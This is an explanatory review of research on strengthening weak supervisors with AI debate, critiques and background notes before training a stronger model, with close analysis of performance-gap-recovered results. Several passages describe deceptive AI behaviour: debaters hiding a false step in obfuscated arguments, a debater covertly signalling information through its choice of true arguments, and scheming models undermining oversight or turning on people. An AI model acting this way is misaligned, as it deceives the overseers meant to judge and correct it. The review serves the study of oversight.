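# Helping weak supervisors with debate and AI critiques before their labels train a stronger model

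## Weak supervision and the proposals to strengthen it

In AI alignment research, weak supervision means training an AI model on labels from a person or model less capable than the one being trained. A label may be an answer to a question, a verdict on someone else's answer, or a preference between two answers. The weak supervisor is the person or model that gives the labels, which are called weak labels because they may be wrong. The strong student is the more capable model that learns from them.

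The problem arises from how companies train their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response people prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one, and often they can't. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even people with doctorates can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives the example of a future model that writes millions of lines of code, which expert programmers would find very hard to follow. When raters are mistaken, the model still learns to produce whatever they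 approve of. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) observes that raters who cannot separate true outputs from false ones will teach a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

One response to weak supervision is to improve the labels, usually by having an AI system help the person who gives them, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. Another is to accept the labels as they are and look for training methods that teach the student model what the supervisor meant without also teaching it the supervisor's mistakes. When the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. In principle, the two approaches can be combined by having a supervisor read a debate or critique before labeling, then training a strong student on the assisted labels. Whether this improves the student has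 to be tested, and few experiments have run the whole sequence.

### The three-step experiment

Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most, in which people supervise a model that surpasses them at everything important. In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed a substitute experiment in which a small model takes the human's place. They followed these steps for each task.

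1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labeled a fresh set of examples, and its predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the model can do at the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

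The student's score normally falls somewhere between the supervisor's and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues summarize its position with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy)

In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 50%. PGR would be 0% if the student only matched its supervisor and 100% if it reached the ceiling.

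Burns and colleagues suggest that PGR can be above zero because a large pretrained model already represents most of what it needs for the task, so the labels have to indicate which task is wanted rather than teach it. Training still pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and a student that did so perfectly would also reproduce the errors, leaving PGR at zero.

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT reward models. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.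 In reward modeling, they usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%. This low recovery is a concern because reward modeling is the task closest to how companies use human judgment in training.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why even these results may overstate how well the method would work for superhuman models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and therefore at copying human errors, whereas today's large models seem to have trouble copying the errors of small ones. Second, pretraining data already contain a lot of human-level work on similar tasks, which may make these abilities easier to elicit than superhuman ones.

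PGR uses the weak supervisor's performance as its baseline, but a large model with no task training may already do better than a small trained one. When it does, some of the "recovered" gap does not come from the weak labels. Hase and colleagues saw this happen in their own experiments, so they use the untrained strong model's performance as the baseline instead.

Assisted labels make PGR harder to interpret, because PGR is measured from the accuracy of the labels, which the assistance changes. In the invented case, suppose that a debate raises the supervisor's labels from 60% to 70% correct, and the student trained on them rises from 70% to 75%. The student has improved, but PGR is still 50%, since the student now gains 5 of a possible 10 points over the labels. If the labels improve just as much but the student stays at 70%, PGR drops to zero even though the student is no worse. An experiment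 that changes the labels therefore has to compare the student's accuracy with and without the help, or measure PGR from the unassisted supervisor's accuracy in both cases.

### Debate, consultancy, critique and easy data

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. The judge is the weak supervisor, whose role here is to decide whether an answer is correct. In the paper's running example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the opponents chose to contest, not every consideration about Alaska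 and Bali, and this keeps the exchange short enough for a weak judge. The debaters in the original proposal pick their own answers and may agree, but experiments usually assign them opposite answers, so one of them has to defend a falsehood.

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They support the claim partly with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge who can only do quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle questions in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length. This works because someone who lies about a large computation must also lie about some part of it.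 The opponent names that part, the liar must defend it, and so on until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which debating agents chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the agents could not falsify the pixels they revealed, and most arguments are not about images.

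*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes this point with everyday questions, such as which restaurant to visit tonight, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a worse case, the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds an argument with a false step somewhere in it, and the honest debater can only guess where the step is, so can't point it out to the judge. The claim is therefore not always true. It may still hold for many questions, with particular debaters and judges, and experiments are needed to determine which.

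Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove in a formal model that even when the verdict is correct, a debater who wins honestly can choose among its true arguments to convey information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow with the number of rounds. This seems a modest worry for a pipeline that keeps only the verdict as a label, provided the judge's later labels are unaffected. It seems more serious where the transcript itself goes into the training data.

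In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent. In the standard setup, that answer has a one-half chance of being correct. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge deals with a lone expert who may be misleading them. Their judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, relying on human advisers who had read them and could reveal verified quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of humans. The human judges began close to chance, so even consultancy left them much better informed, probably because the quotations were real, although the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A method can do better than consultancy without doing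 better than giving judges no help, and experiments do not always test both comparisons.

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong, or right, with an answer. A model reads the answer and writes down a flaw, and the supervisor considers the alleged flaw before deciding. Irving and colleagues place this between plain judging and full debate. People who would never have spotted a subtle error may recognize it once they are shown it. But the alleged flaw may be spurious, and the supervisor may need someone to point that out too, at which point the process is more or less a debate. A critique helps only to the extent that the supervisor can check it, and a critic that finds fault with everything could easily make the labels worse.

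Easy-to-hard generalization avoids unreliable labels by training a model on problems easy enough to label correctly, in the hope that its performance on hard problems improves too. Hase and colleagues compared the same model's performance on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training. Easy data usually produced between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard data did. Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, and found that training at one level of difficulty helps mostly at nearby levels and can hurt performance at distant ones. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, likewise report that models that generate answers lose accuracy when they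 move from easy training problems to hard ones, although Kordi and colleagues read that paper as showing that reward models can generalize from easy problems to hard ones. If debate helps supervisors only with questions near their own level, training on assisted labels will also depend on easy-to-hard generalization for anything above that level.

### Two proposals for joining the methods

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, argues in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that either approach would be enough if it worked perfectly, but that in practice developers will need both. He lists several combinations, three of which matter most here.

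With assisted preferences, people compare responses with the help of an AI system, such as one that writes critiques. Developers then use their best weak-to-strong method to turn their most powerful model into a reward model, and train agents against it. With judged debates, people judge debates between AI systems, and the strongest model learns from their verdicts how to judge new ones. With decomposition, developers break a task into subtasks until the pieces cannot be divided further, and a reward model trained weak-to-strong on human preferences supervises the pieces. In all three proposals, a person, with or without help, produces imperfect judgments, and a stronger model has to extend them to cases the person never saw.

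Leike would like to align models up to about four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute beyond human level. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and the fact that judging is easier than doing might cover one or two more, which leaves one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques. He calls these figures illustrative, but they show that he expected the contributions to add up. An experiment on assisted labels can check whether they do.

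Leike's main worry is that weak-to-strong training, in the cases where it is really needed, demands a "leap of faith on generalization." If nobody can check the student's answers on hard questions, nobody can confirm that it generalized correctly there. Evidence from other settings and occasional, very expensive checks help, but a superhuman model could be expected to know when people are taking the leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. Leike would rather avoid the leap and use weak-to-strong training to cross-check a model trained with scalable oversight, or to get more out of a small number of expensive assisted judgments. He also notes that nobody had yet studied how a reward model trained this way holds up when another model optimizes against it.

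In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh Radhakrishnan goes further and argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction. Both try to get good performance out of a model whose outputs people have trouble evaluating. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to improve what the student learns from the supervisor's labels. Because the goal is the same, he thinks researchers should compare a new method of either kind against baselines of the other kind and against hybrids.

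His leading example is a critique-assisted rating protocol. A human rater compares two responses from a language model and may ask the model to critique both. The rater then records a preference and how confident they are in it. A reward model trains either on the confident comparisons alone, or on all of them with an added term in the training objective that favors confident predictions. In another protocol, a person splits a task into subtasks and assigns them to copies of a weaker model. A stronger model learns to imitate the combined system from labels with added noise, in the hope that it learns something more robust than a simulation of the system.

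Burns and colleagues had already tried several of these methods on unassisted labels, with mixed success. Keeping only the labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. If the critiques work, they may well raise label accuracy into the range where this filter no longer helps, although human confidence might behave differently from a small model's. Random noise in the labels made the student somewhat worse at simulating the supervisor but no more accurate. The added confidence term helped a great deal on language tasks, but OpenAI reported no improvement from it on ChatGPT preference data, which is the kind of data a rating protocol produces.

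Radhakrishnan also explains why the two lines of work had stayed separate. A supervisor must be able to follow a debate or critique to benefit from it. In 2023 the models that could do so were not far below the best models available, so experiments with such supervisors left only a small gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues got their large gaps by using supervisors at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model far too limited to make use of an argument. Small gaps make PGR in the later experiments sensitive to measurement error. If supervisor and ceiling are five points apart, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy moves PGR by 20 points. The constraint should loosen as the strongest models pull further ahead of the weakest ones that can follow an argument, but it shaped the first experiments.

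For evaluation he recommends sandwiching. The experimenters withhold the correct answers in some domain, let a weaker supervisor use any help and any training method to get the best performance out of the strong model, and only then score the result against the withheld answers. A weaker model may stand in for the human. This test assumes that the strong model is not scheming, meaning deliberately undermining the oversight. For a scheming model he wants a harsher test, in which one team supplies a sabotaged model and another has to show that its protocol still works. He is unsure whether anyone could ever have much confidence in weak-to-strong methods if the model is scheming, a doubt similar to Leike's about the leap of faith.

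### What weak-to-strong training adds to assisted labels

One objection to both proposals is that they are just RLHF with better raters. In Leike's first combination, people compare responses with AI help, a large model learns to predict their preferences, and that model trains an agent. Every supervised model has to generalize from imperfect labels, so if "weak-to-strong" only names the hope that this one will do it well, it adds nothing to the pipeline, and any improvement over ordinary RLHF comes from the AI help.

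How the student is trained makes a large difference even when the labels are held fixed. The clearest evidence is the confidence term in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, which reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Debate and AI critiques change the labels and leave the training method alone, which is why Burns and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Some questions remain too hard for the supervisor even after a good debate, and assisted judgments cost too much to collect in large numbers, so the student will still have to go beyond its labels in some cases.

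I think this reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it establishes less than the proposals need. The evidence for it comes from unassisted labels and is weakest on preference data. There, a preliminary round of training on the text of the responses improved PGR, and stopping at the best moment raised it to roughly 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The effects of the two levers also may not add, even though the levers are separate. If a critique corrects only errors that a well-trained student would have ignored anyway, the labels improve but the student does not. If it removes scattered slips but leaves the supervisor with a few consistent, persuasive mistakes, the student could end up worse than the label accuracy suggests. Only an experiment that trains students on both assisted and unassisted labels can tell these cases apart, and the first such experiments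 gave conflicting results on whether debate helps.

### The links of the chain

For AI help to reach a trained model, four things have to go right in order.

Strengthening weak supervision with debate or AI critiques requires four things. First, the debaters or the critic must raise considerations that bear on the correct answer, in a form the supervisor can follow. Second, the supervisor must use this help and be right more often than with no help, not only more often than with a misleading consultant. Third, a strong model trained on the assisted labels must be more accurate than the same model trained on unassisted ones. Fourth, this gain must extend to harder questions, on which the supervisor would have been unreliable even with the help.

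Most studies test one or two of these links. Michael and colleagues tested whether help improves a judge's verdicts, but did not train a student. Burns and colleagues trained many students on labels from supervisors who had no help. Hase and colleagues tested the step to harder questions using only correct labels, so their study had no weak supervisor. A good result at one link does not guarantee a good result at the next, since a judge can ignore a good argument and a student can fail to benefit from better labels.

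## A first test in which background notes helped and debate did not

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a small supervisor either background notes or a debate, then trained a larger student model on the resulting labels. This early experiment measured both models' accuracy with and without help, so it directly tests the second and third links. It does not test the step to harder questions.

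The test used SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Each item pairs a question with one proposed answer, and the supervisor says whether the answer is correct. Half of the proposed answers are correct, so guessing scores 50%. The weak supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-chat, a conversational model with 1.8 billion parameters. Unlike the supervisors of Burns and colleagues, it had no training on the task. The strong student was Qwen-7B, a base model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. An unmodified copy of Qwen-7B was the helper that wrote the notes and debates. The student learned from 5,000 of the supervisor's labels, half of them "correct" and half "incorrect."

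### How the supervisor got its help

The helper was a base model, which does not reliably do what a prompt asks, so Sang and colleagues first showed it example notes. They had the small supervisor write up to 30 words of background knowledge for each of a random sample of questions. The quality of these examples mattered little because they only conveyed the format. The helper then read a few of them, followed by a new question, and continued the pattern by writing a note for that question. The supervisor read this note before judging the proposed answer. The helper saw the question but not the proposed answer, so it had no side to argue for and could simply state the answer if it knew it.

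In the debate, one copy of Qwen-7B had to assume the proposed answer was correct and explain why, while another had to assume it was incorrect. In the second and third rounds, each debater read its opponent's latest explanation and revised its own. The supervisor read only the two most recent explanations, always with the case for the answer first. The prompt described the opponent's explanation as additional information to use and contained no instruction to find the flaw in it, so the exchange was less adversarial than the one Irving and colleagues had proposed.

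Sang and colleagues collected labels after each round of debate and trained a student on each set. Their results were as follows.

| Help for the supervisor | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

The notes improved the labels by 7.3 percentage points and the student by 2.2, perhaps because many of the errors they removed would not have carried over to the student anyway. Debate made the labels worse after every round, but the students trained on them lost less than one point. Sang and colleagues report no error bars. With about 2,000 test items, sampling alone gives each student's score a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the small losses after debate may be noise. The gain from notes is more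 likely to be real, but the results don't show how much it would vary between training runs.

The notes helped in four of the five subjects, most in chemistry. But Sang and colleagues did not separate easy questions from hard ones, so the notes may have helped mainly on questions already close to the supervisor's level. *EnsemW2S* (2025), a later study of combined weak supervisors, separates easy and hard questions, but on a different question set.

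The student, Qwen-7B, evidently knew most of the science before it saw these labels, as Burns and colleagues would expect of a large pretrained model. Even when its supervisor had no help, it scored 15 points above the accuracy of the labels it trained on. Sang and colleagues also tried giving it five weakly labeled examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. It scored 81.9%, almost as much as after training on 5,000 labels. In that version the notes added only 0.2 points, or 0.7 when the prompt also gave a confidence score for each label. How much Qwen-7B knew beforehand is unclear, because the paper gives neither its accuracy without any labels nor its strong ceiling. The missing ceiling also makes it impossible to calculate PGR.

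Another complication is that the helper and the student began as the same model, Qwen-7B. When a note states the answer, the supervisor can copy Qwen-7B's answer into the label, and Qwen-7B then trains on that label. Some of the student's gain may therefore come from labels that better match the answers it would have given before this training. This does no harm when those answers are correct, as they mostly are in school science. But nobody argues against a note, so a mistaken or dishonest helper would have the same influence over the labels. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found such a weakness in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When a lone adviser chose which answer to defend, the judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong.

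At least one later paper uses the idea behind the notes. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) have the strong model write small decision trees about each item, and the weak model selects the informative parts before it labels the item. They report that the method works on six datasets of preference judgments.

### The hydrogen question

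Sang and colleagues include one debate that misled the supervisor. The question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. The debater defending hydrogen called it the most abundant element in living organisms, but conceded that hydrogen does not always count as organic. The opponent correctly replied that organic chemistry studies compounds that contain carbon, but the supervisor still accepted hydrogen.

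When the supervisor judged the same answer without the debate, it rejected hydrogen and proposed "organic compounds" instead. Its reasoning was partly wrong, because it described organic compounds as carbon bonded to non-hydrogen atoms, and most contain hydrogen. The supervisor's knowledge may have been so uncertain that even a poor argument could overturn its correct verdict.

In this example, the debate contained the decisive fact, but the supervisor failed to use it. The debate prompt required a bare yes or no, while the plain prompt left room for an explanation. This difference probably did not cause the failure, since the supervisor gave its verdict before its explanation under the plain prompt, and the prompt with notes also called for a yes or no. A single example cannot show how often debates failed in this way, and Sang and colleagues give no count.

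### Long arguments, factual questions or a weak judge

Sang and colleagues offer two explanations for why debate did worse than no help. They suggest that the debaters, as base models, struggled to follow the instructions, and that the longer text and more intricate logic of a debate were too much for a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters. They also suggest that debate suits subjective reasoning, whereas science questions have definite answers.

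The notes also made the prompt longer, yet they helped, perhaps because they were short and contained no opposing argument. Every debate prompt had both more text and a disagreement, so the experiment does not show which of the two was harmful. A follow-up could test this by giving the supervisor two passages that agree, or irrelevant text of the same length. Comparing rounds does not answer the question either. Label accuracy rose by 2.5 points between the first round and the third, but the supervisor read only the latest explanations, so it did not have to read the whole exchange as rounds were added.

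Studies in which several models discuss a problem offer some indirect evidence. For some of the models in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a longer prompt disrupted reasoning regardless of what the other models had written, which supports the length explanation. Other results point to the arguments themselves. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model judged answers and then debated their verdicts. When they disagreed at the start, wrong arguments swayed the correct copy in 35–40% of cases. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that models often abandon correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy can fall even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. The models in all these studies took part in the discussion, whereas the supervisor in the SciQ experiment only read a debate.

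Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly by having judges of different abilities read debates between copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. On questions where judge and debaters had the same information, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate, while GPT-3.5 did better with it. For Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was not significant. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one also had no significant effect, which would be surprising if length were the main problem. Gemma 7B has about four times as many parameters as the supervisor in the SciQ experiment, so that smaller model may well have failed to make use of a debate too.

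The second explanation, that debate does not suit factual questions, looks weaker. Debate between human experts helped in the study by Michael and colleagues, where the reading questions had definite answers. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Debate can also fail on tasks that do not depend on recalling facts. Elasky and Nakasako report in a LessWrong post that, on programming problems and abstract puzzles, judges did as well or better in nearly every condition when they saw the proposed answers without the arguments.

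In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had humans and AI models judge debates about scientific and technological claims, argued by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, but rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2. Gemma-3-4B was more accurate without debate than people were after it, so the results do not show that people are better judges overall. About half of the people had started with a false general belief about the topic, which left them more to correct.

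Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The supervisor's gain from the notes shows that it lacked information in the SciQ experiment. But a debate gave it that information alongside an argument for the opposite conclusion, and it had to work out which was right. A supervisor that can't do this could easily do worse than it would with no help. This seems the most likely explanation of the result, though no experiment on SciQ has isolated it.

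If this explanation is right, a more capable supervisor, or one with practice at judging debates, should do better. Sang and colleagues expected tuned debaters and a more capable supervisor to improve results. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later reported a benefit after training the weak supervisor on correct labels with debates as context. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, also propose training with a debate score but report no measurement of its effect.

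### Combining several weak supervisors

Combining the predictions of several weak models can also improve labels, without help from a stronger model. Sang and colleagues tried this on SciQ too, but with the older GPT-2 family. Unlike Qwen-1.8B-chat, these supervisors first trained on correct labels. The experiments involved no AI help, but they also test whether more accurate labels produce a more accurate student.

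In bagging, each weak model trains on a different random sample of the data, and the models then vote. A vote among 17 copies of GPT-2 small raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The GPT-2 medium student improved from 65.9% to 67.8% and the GPT-2 large student from 67.6% to 68.8%, but the largest student, GPT-2 XL, stayed at 68.2%. Sang and colleagues suspect that the gap between supervisor and student was too wide. With seven copies of the larger GPT-2 medium as supervisors, label accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.4%, and GPT-2 XL improved from 73.0% to 73.8%.

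The most accurate labels did not produce the best student. Combining predictions from different layers of GPT-2 medium gave labels that were 71.9% correct, half a percentage point more than the vote among seven copies, but GPT-2 XL trained on them reached only 73.1%. The difference between the students is small enough that it could be noise. Alternatively, the two methods may have left different errors in the labels, some of which were easier for a student to copy.

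In boosting, weak models train one after another, and each focuses on the examples earlier ones got wrong. The better of two boosting methods raised label accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5% but did not consistently help the students. GPT-2 medium did not change, GPT-2 large gained 0.8 points, and GPT-2 XL lost 0.6. The other method, AdaBoost, raised label accuracy by only 0.1 points, and all three students became slightly worse. Its later models trained so heavily on difficult examples that they learned little about the task, and the third scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Sang and colleagues attribute the gain in label accuracy to a minority of difficult examples, from which they think the students learned little because those examples were unlike the rest of the data.

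They also combined the background notes with voting. Because Qwen-1.8B-chat's answers vary somewhat from run to run, they ran the whole procedure eleven times and pooled the results. Label accuracy rose from 74.9% with a single run to 76.8%, the highest they report. The student improved from 84.8% to 85.1%, a difference well within sampling error, while labeling took eleven times as much computation.

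## Debate transcripts added to the weak supervisor's training data

The supervisor in the SciQ experiment had not been trained to judge debates before it used them to label questions. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisor on questions, debate transcripts and correct answers, then had it read new debates and produce labels for a student. On all four of their tasks, the student trained on these labels was more accurate than a student whose supervisor had never seen a debate.

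The experiment tests the third link, whether assisted labels produce a better student. It gives only indirect evidence on the second link, whether debate made the supervisor more accurate, because the paper does not report how accurate the assisted labels were. The experiment does not test the step to harder questions.

### From debate to student

The weak supervisor was Qwen-7B. Qwen-14B, a larger model from the same family, played both debaters and was also the strong student. Lang and colleagues ruled out supervisors from the GPT-2 family because they thought these models could not work closely enough with a stronger one. For each task, they sampled up to 20,000 examples, each a question with a proposed answer, and split them in half.

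1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated each example for three turns. One had to argue that the proposed answer was correct and the other that it was incorrect, and chance decided which copy took which side. The first debater made its case, the second made the opposite case and listed flaws in the first, and the first debater replied.
2. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-7B on one half of the examples, with the transcript added to each question and the correct label as the target. They did this four times with four different sets of debates, which gave them four supervisors.
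3. The four supervisors labeled the other half. The average of their predictions became the weak label.
4. Qwen-14B trained on these labels. The paper describes adding transcripts only to the supervisors' inputs, so the student apparently learned to answer from the question alone.

The labels in this pipeline are soft, meaning they are probabilities. If the four supervisors put the chance that an answer is correct at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the student's target is the average, 0.65. Soft labels reflect the supervisors' confidence, so averaging could help the student even when it doesn't change which answer is rated more likely.

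Training on thousands of debates with correct labels can teach a supervisor to follow an argument, but it can also teach it to pick up on the debaters' habits without weighing what they argue. Lang and colleagues prompted their debaters and did not train them to persuade, so Qwen-14B may well write differently when it has to defend a falsehood, for instance by being vaguer or conceding more. A supervisor that relied on these differences would still produce good labels here, but a debater trained to win would presumably lose those habits.

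The one debate printed in the paper shows how thin the arguments could be. The question was what people use to lift scrap iron and other heavy magnetic materials, and the proposed answer, electromagnets, was correct. The opponent claimed that electromagnets are too weak to lift heavy objects and serve only to hold and manipulate them. The debater defending electromagnets replied that they do lift magnetic materials, so the opponent's argument was flawed. Lang and colleagues say this reply convincingly exposes a false claim, but it only repeats the original claim, and a reader who did not already know the answer would have little reason to prefer either side.

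### Results on four tasks

SciQ contains the science exam questions from the earlier experiment. BoolQ tests reading comprehension with yes/no questions, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reasoning about short texts. AnthropicHH contains human preferences between responses from an AI assistant. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGR in parentheses.

| Task | Weak supervisor, no debate | Student, plain training on its labels | Student, same labels with confidence term | Student, labels from four debate-trained supervisors | Strong ceiling |
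|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1) | 91.4 (41.2) | 92.6 (76.5) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3) | 88.2 (56.4) | 88.7 (69.2) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.8 (56.5) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.5 (35.0) | 50.2 (70.0) | 50.8 |

On SciQ, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 93.4 − 90.0 = 3.4 points. The student trained with debate gained 92.6 − 90.0 = 2.6 points, so its PGR is 2.6 / 3.4 = 76.5%. The student trained without debate gained 1.5 points, for a PGR of 44.1%.

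Lang and colleagues measured PGR from the unassisted supervisor throughout, so the two students' figures are comparable. But they also conclude from the positive PGRs that students outperformed their supervisors under every method. For the debate student, a positive PGR shows only that it beat a Qwen-7B that never read a debate, whereas its labels came from four that did. The student went well beyond its supervision if those labels were 90.5% correct on SciQ, but only matched it if they were 92.6% correct, in which case the whole improvement came from better labels. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads a 14-billion-parameter model's arguments may not be much weaker than the larger model on school science.

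The confidence term that helped so much in Burns and colleagues' experiments made little difference here. It beat plain training only on BoolQ, by 0.2 points, and did worse on SciQ and CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues suggest that Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B were too close in size for it to matter. They report no results for a student trained with both the confidence term and the debate labels, so we can't tell whether the gains from better labels and better training would add together.

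### Large percentages of small gaps

The rise in PGR from 44.1% to 76.5% on SciQ corresponds to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of combined weak supervisors, lists the standard SciQ test set at 1,000 questions. On a test of that size, the debate student got 11 more questions right.

Sampling alone would give each student's score a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is 24 points of PGR when the gap is only 3.4. Some of this error cancels out because both students answer the same questions, but training the same model with different random seeds also produces different scores. Lang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for the student. They used OpenAI's published code. In the notes to that code, Burns and colleagues say it gives results similar to their own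 with large differences in model size and multiple seeds, but Qwen-14B is only twice the size of Qwen-7B.

The problem is worst on AnthropicHH, where the supervisor scored 48.8% and the ceiling, Qwen-14B trained on correct labels, was only 50.8%. Guessing should score about 50%, so Qwen-14B learned almost nothing about which responses people prefer, even from correct labels. One reason may be that the task was nearly impossible in this form. If Lang and colleagues converted it as they describe for multiple-choice questions, the model saw a single response and had to predict whether people had preferred it to another it could not see.

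On AnthropicHH, the debate student's 50.2% accuracy gives a PGR of 70%, because it covers 1.4 of the 2.0 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. A coin flip would score 50.0% and reach a PGR of 60%, well above the 35% for plain training. This result is therefore not evidence that debate helps with preference data.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses a related version of PGR, warns that the measure is noisy and can become arbitrarily large when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. It therefore averages the underlying scores before computing the ratio. This method gives a PGR of 44% for plain training and 69% with debate across SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The average difference in accuracy is 0.8 points.

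The debate student did slightly better on all three tasks. If debate made no difference, it would still come out ahead on all three about one time in eight, so luck could explain the result, though it isn't the most likely explanation. The more important question is which part of the procedure produced the gain.

### One debate or four

Lang and colleagues got their main results with a "debate ensemble" of four supervisors, each reading a different debate about every question. They also tried a single supervisor, and a "finetune ensemble" of four supervisors that read the same debate but trained with different random seeds. The next table gives the accuracy of the students trained on each set of labels, and the results for two alternatives to debate.

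| Help for the supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Debate, single supervisor | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Debate, finetune ensemble | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Debate, debate ensemble | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |

A single debate-trained supervisor improved the student by 0.2 points on three tasks and not at all on AnthropicHH. Differences this small could easily be noise. Averaging four supervisors given the same debate added at most another 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from giving the four supervisors different debates, which added 0.8 of the total 1.1 points on SciQ.

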